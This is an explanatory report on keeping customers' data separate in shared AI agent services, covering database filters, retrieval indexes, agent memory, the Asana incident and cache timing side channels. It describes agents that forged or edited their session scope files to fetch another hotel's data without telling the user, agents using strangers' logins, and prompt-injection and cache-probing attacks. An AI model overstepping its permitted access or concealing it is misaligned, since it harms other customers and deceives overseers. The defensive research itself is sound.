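Baig and colleagues report that one version of the tenant filter was 57 times slower than another. Both versions isolate tenants correctly, so the figure does not measure how much isolation slows the database.

The difference comes from how each version uses the index, a sorted list that lets a database go straight to the rows it needs. When a credential covers several tenants, the filter must check whether each row's tenant is in a set. One version wraps the tenant column in a function, which forces the database to read the whole index. With three tenants, this took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. The other turns the set into a small temporary table and looks up each tenant in the index, which took 101 milliseconds. Writing the three tenants directly into the query took 81 milliseconds, but the application would then have to build the filter itself each time, which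 the paper's design is meant to avoid.

The live system, with its single module, took 453 milliseconds for three tenants. Between 10 and 15 tenants, the database switched to a different way of running the query, and the time rose from about one second to ten. The hypothetical bookkeeping firm, with 12 clients, would fall within that range. Baig and colleagues attribute most of the delay to a missing index, but they could not add the index to confirm this because they were working on a read-only copy.

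Applications normally keep database connections open and reuse them across requests, because opening a new one is slow. If a connection keeps the tenant setting of a previous user from another company, even a correct query returns that company's data. The hotel system avoids this by opening a new connection for every request, which takes a median of 638 milliseconds, compared with 30 for a typical query. Part of that delay came from the private network used for the measurements. The system's developers now think that reusing connections and resetting the tenant each time is worth reconsidering, though a failed reset would cause the same leak.

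### Testing the tool's design

To test whether the tenant argument makes a difference in practice, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with agents doing hotel administration. Each agent acted for an account covering three hotels but was working for only one of them. The agent had no database credentials and got its data through a tool server. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed that a tool had returned another hotel's records.

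The tools came in three versions, or arms. In arm A, the model named a hotel and the server checked that the account covered it. In arm B, the tools had no hotel argument, and the server took the hotel from the session. Arm C added to arm A a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, regardless of any later text.

The agents received four kinds of request. One was a harmless control, and another was a plausible business request from the user to compare the hotel's figures with those of a second hotel. The other two were attacks, one a message disguised as a system directive and the other an instruction hidden in a guest note that the tool returned. The table shows how often arm A leaked.

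| Model | Plausible request | Fake directive | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Agents tried to fetch the second hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials with a plausible request, and the server supplied it all 26 times. The server in arm A is designed to return data for any hotel that the account covers, so the experiment measured only how often the agents tried to fetch it.

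It is also debatable whether those 26 cases were breaches. A manager responsible for three hotels may want to compare them, and the account had permission to see all three. Baig and colleagues answer that the server cannot distinguish a legitimate comparison from an illegitimate one, so the decision should not depend on the model. That is a good reason to set the scope of the agent's access before it starts work. The hidden-instruction test is better evidence about the danger that a stranger's text poses. In that test, only Gemini leaked data, in half of its trials.

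With the standing instruction in arm C, none of the 33 trials with the plausible request leaked data, although the reported confidence interval allows for a failure rate of up to 10%. Claude leaked data in none of its 18 trials, compared with all 18 without the instruction. The other 15 trials used GPT-5.6, which had refused even without the instruction. Baig and colleagues did not test arm C on Gemini or GPT-5.4-mini, the models that had most often obeyed the fake directive.

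In arm B, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel. The paper also reports no leaks in 108 trials of the two attacks under arms B and C, but all of these trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had resisted the same attacks in arm A. The trials are therefore weak evidence that the tool's design prevented leaks. The main evidence is that the model had no way to name a hotel.

The experiment did not test keeping the hotel argument and checking it against the hotel in the current session, which would also have blocked all 26 reads. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) tested a similar control for payments. It compares the values in each call with a list that the operator has approved and the model cannot change. It blocked all 29 unauthorised calls that an attacking model produced over 40 rounds, even though that model could see why each earlier attempt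 had failed.

Every tool needs such a check, and common software for building agents does not supply it. Mellafe Zuvic inspected LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are permitted. They may verify that an account number is text without checking whose account it is. Leaving tenant identifiers out of a tool's arguments seems safer, because programmers then have one fewer check to remember when they write a new tool.

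### Agents that changed their own scope

Twelve of the 56 plausible requests in arm B still ended with another hotel's data. Eleven of these cases involved Gemini and one involved GPT-5.4-mini. None of the 12 agents told the user what it had done.

These agents could run commands on the machine, and the experiment kept the session's permitted hotel in an ordinary file that they could edit. When the tool offered no way to request the other hotel's data, five agents created a new session file naming that hotel, and seven changed the file they already had. When they called the tool again, the server read the false scope and returned the data. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and the request they were trying to complete was an ordinary business one.

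The study's first detector looked for session files in unexpected places and found only the five new ones. The researchers caught the other seven by checking which hotel was active at each call. Some agents also borrowed session files from neighbouring trials, so the log recorded their actions under another trial's name. If the hypothetical seller's agent used another buyer's credential, the log would likewise show that buyer's name, which could mislead the seller's investigator.

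The live hotel system carries the scope in a signed token, which an agent cannot alter without the private key. Baig and colleagues sent the system seven kinds of missing, expired or altered credentials, and it refused them all. They did not test whether it correctly accepts a valid token from start to finish. A signature would not stop an agent from using somebody else's valid token, so the agent needs to have no access to tokens.

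The researchers first suspected that access to a command line explained the cheating. They ran Claude in arm B 15 times with a command line and 15 times without, and it leaked nothing in any run. An agent must be able to write files to forge its scope, but it may not do so even when it can. The seller controls which files and commands the agent can reach, whereas the model's behaviour may change with the provider's next release.

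### Detection, training and structural controls

Sellers can also resist prompt injection by scanning incoming text for instructions, marking untrusted material so that the model treats it as data, or choosing a model trained to prioritize the developer's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts that such measures can reduce attacks but doubts that they will ever eliminate them.

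He draws a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model does not separate the two, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends using ordinary, predictable software to limit what they can do. He adds that a system that could not tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

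Training helps, as the difference between GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 suggests, but it is hard to predict whether a result from one test will hold in another setting. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with attacks written to look like part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 leading ones. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, yet in the hotel experiment, a model that identified itself as Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 27 of 36 attacks. The two tests used different attacks and software, and a seller's own documents and tools would differ from those in either test.

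Even a low failure rate matters at the volume a shared agent handles. If one in 10,000 of the hypothetical agent's 400,000 monthly invoices contained an attack, the agent would receive 40 attacks a month. Filters and training that together stopped 39 would still let one through. A token for a single tenant and a filter in the database would prevent the agent's tools from returning another buyer's invoices in response to that attack.

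The evidence for the complete design is limited. Baig and colleagues studied one system, used one account to test how the live server separates customers' data, and did not compare their design with a competing one on the same database. They argue that the design is secure but do not give a machine-checked proof. Nobody seems to have published a reply or repeated their experiment. Still, the recommendation does not depend much on their percentages. Mellafe Zuvic and David C reach similar conclusions from different starting points, and row-level security was an established database feature before agents used it.

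Structural controls also do not remove the need for detection and training. The hypothetical agent could stay within the furniture maker's data and still pay a fraudulent invoice, or email the company's prices to a supplier it has permission to contact. *DelegateGuard* contains a proof that permissions alone cannot prevent the leak in the second example. If an agent is allowed to send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, a control that ignores the content and quantity of that data cannot stop the agent from revealing secrets. The seller would have to inspect the messages or ask a person to approve them.

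## Shared document indexes, memory and logs

A database query for unpaid invoices specifies which records to return. Agents also need a looser kind of search because letters, contracts and scanned invoices do not fit neatly into tables. A clerk at the furniture maker might ask the hypothetical invoice agent whether a timber mill has ever accepted late payment, and the answer could be in any of several thousand letters. The agent searches for text similar in meaning to the question, regardless of who owns the text.

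### How an agent finds documents

When a buyer adds a document, the seller's software cuts it into chunks of a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers called a vector, and chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software keeps the vectors in an index. When the clerk asks a question, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the index returns the chunks with the closest vectors. The agent's program then adds those chunks to the text the language model reads. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

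Suppose the hypothetical seller keeps the documents of all 400 buyers in one index. The furniture maker's competitor buys from the same mill and once wrote to it to negotiate a late payment. That letter may match the clerk's question better than any of the furniture maker's own documents, in which case the index would rank it first and the model would use it in the answer.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. Search software ranks documents by how well they match a query, while permission depends on a policy about who may see them, and neither can be worked out from the other. A safe search has to return only this set:

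{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

Here *D* is the document collection, *d* a document, *q* the query, θ the lowest acceptable relevance, and *P* the policy that determines whether user *u* may see *d*. An ordinary search applies only the first condition, relevance. The clerk in the example did nothing wrong, but a dishonest buyer could exploit the same gap. Gaire and colleagues describe a tenant wording a query so that its vector falls close to the vectors of another tenant's documents.

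### Checking permission before the model reads

Arceo and Narsing, who work for the business-software company Red Hat, built their design into OGX, an open-source framework for running agents. The design has three layers. When a document arrives, the software labels it with its tenant, and every chunk inherits the label. When a user searches, the server checks whether that user may use the index, then discards any chunk whose label does not match the user's tenant. All tenants share the language model, which receives only the remaining chunks.

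The design assumes that the model may reveal anything it reads, so the check has to happen before the model reads any data. The agent's whole cycle of model and tool calls also runs on the server, because a program on the customer's side could skip the check.

To test this, Arceo and Narsing invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. They sent 90 prompt injections and 300 queries seeking another tenant's documents, such as a finance user asking for engineering files. Without the permission check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one chunk belonging to another tenant. The injections succeeded 80% of the time when the customer's program ran the cycle and 62% when the server did. With the check, nothing leaked in either arrangement.

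A working filter should allow no leaks, so the result mainly confirms that the software applied it every time. The filter also depends on correct labels. If the hypothetical seller's upload page labeled the competitor's letters as the furniture maker's, the filter would let the furniture maker see them. The figure of nearly 100% comes from queries designed to retrieve other tenants' documents. In a separate test with artificial vectors, where different tenants' documents were almost identical, 52% of unfiltered queries leaked. That test is probably closer to the situation of 400 companies that all store invoices.

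The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search: 14 to confirm the user's identity, 5 to find the tenant's store, and less than one to evaluate the policy. No user would notice this delay, because a call to the language model took between three and seven seconds. Moving the cycle to the server added about three seconds, which users might notice, but a seller that hosts its own agent already runs the cycle there.

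### Filtering before or after the search

The software can filter by tenant before the search, so that it searches only one tenant's chunks, or afterwards, by discarding other tenants' chunks from the results. Both methods keep tenants' documents separate, but in a large pool only filtering before the search returns useful results.

Assume that the 400 hypothetical buyers own equal numbers of documents and that ownership does not affect search ranking. The ten closest chunks then include, on average, 10/400 = 0.025 chunks belonging to the buyer that asked. If the seller filters by buyer after the search, about 39 searches in 40 return nothing, and the software would have to fetch 4,000 chunks to get an average of ten usable ones. If the seller filters before the search, every search returns ten.

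Real documents are less interchangeable than this, since a question that quotes the furniture maker's order number will tend to find that order. But Arceo and Narsing measured the same decline. They used a database that could filter only after searching, and had it fetch five times as many chunks as it needed. With 100 chunks in the index, it found all the right ones. With 1,000 it found 10%, and with 50,000 it found 0.2%. Databases that filter during the search do not have this problem, and Arceo and Narsing recommend them for live services. Empty results can also become a security risk, because a developer whose customers complain that the agent finds nothing may be tempted to loosen the filter.

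OGX filters results even when the database should already have done so, which catches cases where the database did not apply the filter it was given. Filtering afterwards is the weaker method, but this seems a sensible use of it.

The filter also needs up-to-date labels. Many services keep vectors in one database, ownership records in a second and recent answers in a third, and have to copy every change between them. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, put everything in a single PostgreSQL database, so that a document and its ownership record change in the same step. In a test with 50,000 documents, no tenant received another's data, and searches limited to one tenant took 74% less time than in the conventional arrangement.

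### Separate indexes, namespaces and labels

A seller can separate buyers' data in three ways. With metadata filters, all chunks share one index and each search adds a condition on the tenant label. A namespace is a named partition inside an index, and each search specifies one partition. The seller can also build a separate index for each buyer. Gaire and colleagues note that Amazon's guidance favours separate indexes or namespace filters. The table shows what would happen in the hypothetical service if a programmer made a mistake.

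| | Search omits the tenant | Search names the wrong tenant | What the seller maintains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata filter | Returns chunks from any of the 400 buyers | Returns another buyer's chunks | One index |
| Namespace | Often an error or an empty result, depending on the product | Returns another buyer's chunks | One index with 400 partitions |
| Separate index with its own credential | Fails, because the search has no index to use | Fails, because the credential does not match | 400 indexes and 400 credentials |

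The separate credential provides most of the protection in the last row. If one password opened all 400 indexes, a query that named the wrong tenant would return another buyer's chunks, as it does with a namespace. A seller that divides its index carefully can still leave the database itself open through weak authentication or badly set permissions, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in retrieval systems, describes as an overlooked risk in vector databases.

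In Arceo and Narsing's test with artificial vectors, separate indexes found the right chunks as reliably as a filtered shared index. The filtered index had higher precision, the share of returned chunks that are relevant, at 43% against 20% for separate indexes. An unfiltered index also scored 20%, so the filter probably raised precision by returning fewer chunks.

### What the agent remembers

Many agents write notes about finished tasks and search them later. After paying the mill for the competitor, the hypothetical agent might note that the mill gives a 3% discount for payment within ten days. If all buyers' notes go into one store, the agent can retrieve that note while working for the furniture maker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on MemLeak, a study with invented users that traced such leaks to retrieval from a shared store. Dividing the store,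 filtering by owner, or checking the owner of each retrieved note was enough to stop the leaks.

Some agent software does none of these. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) used crafted prompts to extract stored records from agents whose software kept all users' histories together. Other software separates notes by agent rather than by customer. In *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, every database query for notes includes the agent's identifier, and a caller with the right identifier can extract everything that agent stored. If the hypothetical seller ran one agent under one identifier for all 400 buyers, that filter would not separate the buyers' notes.

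Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested shared memory in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 invented users. They stored 763 of those users' logins in notes in a single memory. When an agent started a task, the software gave it the five most relevant notes. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, those notes included another user's login. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only dividing the memory by user reduced it to zero.

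The agents rarely used these logins. In the main comparison, one model did so in none of 60 runs or three of 60, depending on how the notes were worded. In a harder test that So and colleagues then built, the memory lacked the user's own login for one app and presented another person's in its place. All seven models used the other person's login, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each, and changed that person's account in 4 to 15. One agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine checks that AppWorld uses to decide whether a task has succeeded.

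Naming the owner in each note prevented nearly all of this misuse. In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes carried names, misuse fell from 92 runs to one. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials was much less effective, cutting misuse from 31 runs to 13 with one model and from 31 to 25 with another. When the notes named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from the authenticated session and using it in addition to a divided store.

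Their study counts harm only when the agent changes something in the other person's account. But a seller that has promised tenant isolation breaks that promise as soon as the login enters the model's text, because the model might repeat it and a log might store it. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) similarly argues against filtering an agent's answers, because by then the model has read the forbidden fact and may draw on it even in an answer that looks harmless.

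Liu's alternative is to record who was present when the agent learned each fact. The agent may use the fact later only if everyone now in the conversation was in that original audience:

*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*)

The agent may use a fact in a conversation only if everyone who can see the conversation is in the fact's permitted audience. For example, if a furniture maker's finance manager tells the agent about a planned merger in private, the agent can mention it to the manager again but not in a group that includes the warehouse staff. If the software cannot tell who is present, it uses only public facts. No forbidden fact got through in 79 synthetic scenarios, though Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule itself.

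This rule works at a finer level than tenants, but the problem it exposed affects tenants too. Liu's system writes summaries that combine facts from several conversations, and nobody can later tell which facts came from whom. The system therefore lets only the agent's owner see such summaries. If the hypothetical agent summarised 12 buyers' dealings with the mill in one note, no label on that note would be right, so the seller should summarise each buyer's notes separately.

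*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that even when memory is divided, a malicious outside tool can collect a user's memories, because agents routinely include remembered details in the requests they send to tools.

### Conversation history and cached answers

An agent usually rereads the earlier part of a conversation before each reply. If the hypothetical bookkeeping firm finishes one client's invoices and starts on another's in the same conversation, the first client's figures stay in the text the agent rereads. A new token limited to the second client restricts what the agent's tools can fetch, but it does not remove those figures. The seller can prevent this carryover by starting a new conversation whenever the tenant changes. It should also check who owns a saved conversation each time it loads one, because a program that looks up conversations by number alone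 could load another buyer's.

Shared history can change results without revealing any secrets. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a hospital database agent with shared memory and a Slack agent with a shared conversation history. One user gave the agent a harmless local rule, such as that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent then did a related task for a second user, who meant the calendar year. The first user's rule changed the second user's result in 57% to 71% of runs, although all the tasks had succeeded without it.

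Yang and colleagues chose rules that were likely to interfere, so the percentages do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, but the damage can occur without an attacker. In the hypothetical service, if the competitor told the agent to ignore price differences below 5%, the agent might apply that rule to the furniture maker too and approve its overcharged invoices. Rewriting each interaction to remove local rules before storing it cut the rate from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases, where the memory also held program code. Separate stores would keep the competitor's rule away from the furniture maker, though colleagues within one company could still affect each other.

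A cache of finished answers creates a more direct leak. To save money, a seller may store the agent's answers and reuse them when a similar question arrives. The furniture maker and its competitor could both ask, word for word, "What did we pay the mill last month?" If the cache looks only at the question, whoever asks second gets the other company's figure, and the agent never runs the search that would have checked permission. Gaire and colleagues note that some frameworks can label cached entries by tenant, and they recommend that every component, including the cache, check a token that names the tenant. (Caches inside the software that runs the language model hold partly processed text instead of answers, and can leak through timing.)

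### Traces and support logs

A conventional web application's log may record little more than the time of a request, the page and an error code. To find out why an agent made a mistake, developers need a trace, a step-by-step record of the model's inputs, its tool calls and their results. A trace of the hypothetical agent can therefore contain whole invoices, retrieved letters and sometimes credentials.

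These copies can leak in ordinary ways. A support worker might attach the competitor's trace to a reply meant for the furniture maker. A page where buyers review their agent's activity might select traces by agent instead of by tenant, and so show each buyer the traces of every other buyer of that agent. Programs that run under a broad execution role may be able to read the log files directly, even if the review page restricts access. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) measures leaks through shared logging separately from leaks through prompts and stolen database credentials.

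The seller can label each entry with its tenant when writing it, check that label on every read, and remove secrets before storing anything. It can also delete the detailed text after a few days, but deleting too much makes a leak impossible to investigate. A useful compromise is to keep identifiers for longer, recording which user searched, for which tenant, and who owned each chunk returned. Those records would show whether the furniture maker received the competitor's letter without the seller keeping another copy of it.

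### Models tuned on buyers' data

To improve its agent, the hypothetical seller might fine-tune the language model, which means training it further, on invoices from its 400 buyers. Training spreads the invoices' influence across the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights aren't labeled by tenant, so no filter can remove the competitor's contribution before the model answers the furniture maker. When a buyer leaves, the seller can delete that buyer's documents from an index, but it may have to retrain the model to remove their influence.

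*Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a broad survey, lists attacks that extract training text from models and attacks that determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It also lists defences, including cleaning the data before training and differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the model. If each invoice counts as a separate record, differential privacy may not hide a price that appears in 1,000 of a competitor's invoices. The seller would need to treat all of one buyer's data as a single record, which usually requires more noise.

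Arceo and Narsing's design does not stop a model from revealing what it learned in training. They say a separate model for each buyer would, but consider this impractical at scale. A seller could train a small add-on for each buyer and leave the main model unchanged, or train on invented invoices. The simplest choice is to leave buyers' data out of training and supply each buyer's documents through a filtered search.

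### The Asana incident

In 2025 a flaw in a shared tool server run by Asana, a project management software company, could have let about 1,000 organisations see one another's data. Asana released the server on 1 May as an optional feature that let AI products such as ChatGPT and Copilot work with a customer's Asana data. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), the flaw appears to have been there from the first day. Asana found it on 4 June.

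Asana told customers that users of the server might have been able to see information from other organisations. Nudge Security lists this information as tasks, project details, team information, comments and uploaded files. The exposure was limited to the kinds of object each user had permission to open. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that it affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers.

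Asana said that no hack had taken place, and UpGuard reported no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw or seen another company's data. TechRadar wrote that the platform had been leaking data for a month, but Asana said only that it could have been. Exposure did not require an attacker, because a user who asked a chatbot an ordinary question about their own projects might have received information about another company's. Asana asked customers to look for such data and delete it.

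Customers learned about the problem slowly. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) preserves the company's status messages. On 5 June, Asana announced that the server was "undergoing maintenance", and it first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified affected customers. The server returned on 17 June, but Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. UpGuard's praise for the company's openness seems generous, since anyone relying on the status page would have believed for 11 days that the server was down for routine maintenance.

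Asana has not publicly explained the coding error. Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, found no details of it in the company's incident report, and a spokesperson did not answer questions about the bug. One editor of the SANS security newsletter *NewsBites* attributed the flaw to incomplete enforcement of access controls, and another called it a logic flaw. Both descriptions are plausible but fit almost any failure of this kind. A missing tenant filter, a cache without tenant labels or a reused database connection could each have produced what Asana described. Asana promised a full report to customers who asked for one, so some may know more.

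Asana built the server and offered it directly to its own customers rather than through a marketplace, but the case shows that the mechanism occurs in a real service. Many organisations shared one tool server, and it could return the wrong organisation's data even when users had logged in properly. The cause remains undisclosed, so companies that sell similar servers through marketplaces cannot check their own code for the same mistake.

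## Timing leaks from shared model caches

A buyer's text can also leak, in a weaker sense, through the language model. Model servers reuse what they computed for earlier requests, which makes the answer start sooner. A buyer who measures the delay may learn that another customer recently sent the same text, even though the model never repeats any of it.

### What the server keeps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a later token, the model compares it with the earlier keys to determine which parts of the text are relevant, then uses the corresponding values. The server keeps the keys and values in memory so the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, or KV cache.

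A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the tokens before it. Two requests with the same beginning therefore have the same keys and values up to the first difference, and the server can compute them once for both. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests that start "Help me translate this sentence into", where one continues with "English" and the other with "French". The server can reuse the keys and values for everything before the language. It can reuse none of them for a request that starts "Translate this sentence", because the first token is different.

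The model has to read the whole prompt before it can write anything, so skipping a long beginning that is already cached makes the first word arrive sooner. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says this cuts the wait by up to 80%. OpenAI also now discounts reused text by up to 95%. Agents gain more than most software because every request repeats the same long instructions and tool descriptions.

*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes attacks that recover a user's text from the keys and values stored in a model's cache. A cache therefore needs as much protection as the prompts, even if it holds keys and values rather than the text, as OpenAI says its cache does. These attacks require access to the cache, unlike a timing attack, which needs only an ordinary account.

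### What a fast answer gives away

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that one graphics processor saved 68 milliseconds by skipping 1,024 tokens and about 300 by skipping 4,096. Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent starts each prompt with 3,072 tokens of instructions, followed by a 1,024-token price offer from a timber mill. With an empty cache, the model needs about 300 milliseconds to read the prompt. Usually some buyer has just used the agent, so the instructions are in the cache and the model needs only about 70 milliseconds to read the offer. If another buyer has recently submitted the same offer, the model has almost nothing left to read.

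The furniture maker's competitor, which also received the offer, could submit it to the agent and time the answer. A first word that comes 70 milliseconds early would suggest that another of the 400 buyers is considering the same offer, but wouldn't show which one. The competitor gets only one clean measurement, because its own request puts the offer in the cache.

An attacker who knows only the beginning of a text can guess the next piece, check whether the match has grown, and continue from the correct guess. If a text has eight unknown words, each with four possibilities, there are 65,536 possible texts, but guessing one word at a time takes at most 32 attempts. This works only if the cache reveals matches in small steps. The open-source server vLLM stores its cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so a guess must complete a whole block correctly to produce a match.

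### The first attack and the first audit

Wu and colleagues recovered prompts piece by piece on a server in their own laboratory. They ran the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one graphics processor with SGLang, another open-source server program. They watched the order in which answers came back instead of measuring time. At the time, SGLang first served the waiting request whose beginning matched the most cached text, so a correct guess was answered before the wrong ones.

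The attacker was an ordinary user who knew the server's default settings and how the model splits text into tokens. A second language model on the attacker's own machine suggested likely next tokens. The table shows how many prompts the attack recovered in full.

| Prompts | Attacker knows nothing | Attacker knows the template | Attacker knows the user's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 templates with blanks to fill in | 56 | 170 | 102 |
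| 153 prompts that assign the model a role | 120 | 151 | 150 |
| 1,000 instructions | 899 | 997 | 995 |

The paper's headline success rates of 95%, 99% and 98% are higher because they include partial recoveries. Knowing the template helped most, which matters for agents because all buyers of one agent use the same template. In one health prompt, 60 requests recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height. Without such help, recovering a single unusual token could take thousands of requests.

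Only one simulated user was sending prompts in these tests, so little else competed for memory. In a separate test, the attack remained effective with up to 200 users, who together sent less than one request a second, but became less effective with more users. Wu and colleagues did not try it on a public cloud, where the attacker's guess may reach a different machine from the victim's prompt. SGLang has also changed, and the version that Sun and Xiao examined serves requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal this attack used.

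In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent another with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for the second account's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

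Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within each customer's organisation, as did Anthropic's. After the researchers notified the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

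Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts from these services because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token invalidates every later guess.

### Why disguising the delay fails

Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could keep one shared cache and delay each fast answer until it would have arrived without the cache. They noted that the provider would still save computing time.

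Sun and Xiao found that when one request skips cached tokens, the requests queued behind it also finish sooner, because common model servers process queued requests in steps and never pause while work is waiting. In their test, when one request skipped 1,024 tokens, all 16 requests in the queue finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can surround a guess with other requests of its own and time those instead of the guess.

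The attack's advantage is the chance that it answers "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the chance that it gives that answer when the text is not. An advantage of 0 is no better than random guessing, and an advantage of 1 means the attack is always right. On one vLLM server with recorded customer traffic, running at up to half its capacity, a single guess had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

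Small random delays hardly helped. The attack still scored above 0.98 against the delays proposed in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), which typically vary by about 20 milliseconds. To bring the score down to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, which would defeat the purpose of caching.

They also prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. For customers within normal rate limits,

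average gain ≤ *R* × *k* × *ε*

Here *k* is the number of other accounts that sent the text, *ε* is the largest advantage the provider allows an attacker, and *R* is the range of possible benefits. If response times vary by at most one second, two other accounts sent the text, and the provider allows an advantage of 0.01, a customer saves at most 20 milliseconds on average. If the provider allows no leakage, customers gain nothing from each other's text, and only the provider benefits.

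*Mirage* (2026) describes another defense, which disguises the timing only after the server notices a pattern of requests typical of an attacker trying many continuations. Sun and Xiao did not test it, but a single check for a known document would probably not produce that pattern. They did test CacheSolidarity, which marks a cached block after a second customer uses it and restricts later reuse. In their test, an attacker could use the marks to learn what the victim had sent, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

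### Many buyers behind one provider account

Most large providers now separate caches by customer account or a similar unit. The hypothetical seller sends all 400 buyers' requests through one provider account, so those buyers would share a cache. The table shows the level at which each service separates caches and what further separation a seller can add.

| Service | Who can share a cache | What a seller can do to separate buyers |
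|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in one organisation | Send a different cache key for each buyer |
| Azure OpenAI | Users in one Azure subscription | Open more subscriptions |
| Anthropic, bought directly | Users in one workspace | Create up to 100 workspaces |
| Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Users in one organisation | Use separate organisations |
| vLLM, run by the seller | Everyone using the server | Send a secret salt with each request |

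The Azure entry comes from Microsoft's documentation, and the Anthropic entries come from *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026). *KeyPooling* points out that a seller can run out of separate domains. With 100 workspaces for 400 buyers, the hypothetical seller would have to put about four buyers in each workspace.

The best evidence about pooled accounts comes from relays, services that forward many customers' requests to model providers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested the relay OpenRouter with three providers in late 2025. None of the three providers shared a cache between accounts that contacted it directly. When requests went through OpenRouter's shared credentials, a second customer's request reused the first customer's text every time at Groq and in 4.8% of cases at OpenAI. Timing also revealed sharing at Fireworks. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider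 keys.

Fahey reported the leak to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company asked to see the code but did not reply after he sent an invitation. In 2026, Sun and colleagues still found caches shared between OpenRouter accounts for 12 of the 28 popular models they considered. Most of the others were untested or gave inconclusive results.

Sun and colleagues also examined five open-source gateways, programs companies can use to run their own relays. None assigned each customer a separate provider credential by default. With a shared credential, all five let one customer's request reuse cached text from another's, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The test did not require measuring response times, because providers report how many tokens came from the cache. In the OpenAI tests, OpenAI reported 0 cached tokens for the first customer's new text and 1,408 for the second customer's copy of it.

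Buyers of a finished agent see less than a relay's customers. The hypothetical agent would return a decision about an invoice, and the competitor would have to spot a 70-millisecond difference in a process that includes several model calls and accounting system look-ups. This would be much easier if the seller displayed the provider's token counts on a usage page or let buyers send prompts almost directly to the model.

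In its current documentation, OpenAI recommends that sellers use a separate `prompt_cache_key` for each customer and says this helps prevent one customer from probing another's cache. In August, Sun and colleagues had found no provider that offered such a separation as a security guarantee, and "helps prevent" is still not a guarantee. For OpenAI's older models, the key mainly influences which machine receives a request, so Fahey warns that requests from two customers with different keys could still reach the same machine.

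In a small test, a gateway derived the key from the customer's verified identity. Reuse between customers fell from three out of three trials to none, while customers could still reuse their own text. As with an external ID, the seller itself has to choose the key. It also has to check that every route to the model passes the key on. One adapter in the gateway LiteLLM dropped it, which put the customers back in one cache.

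### What separation costs

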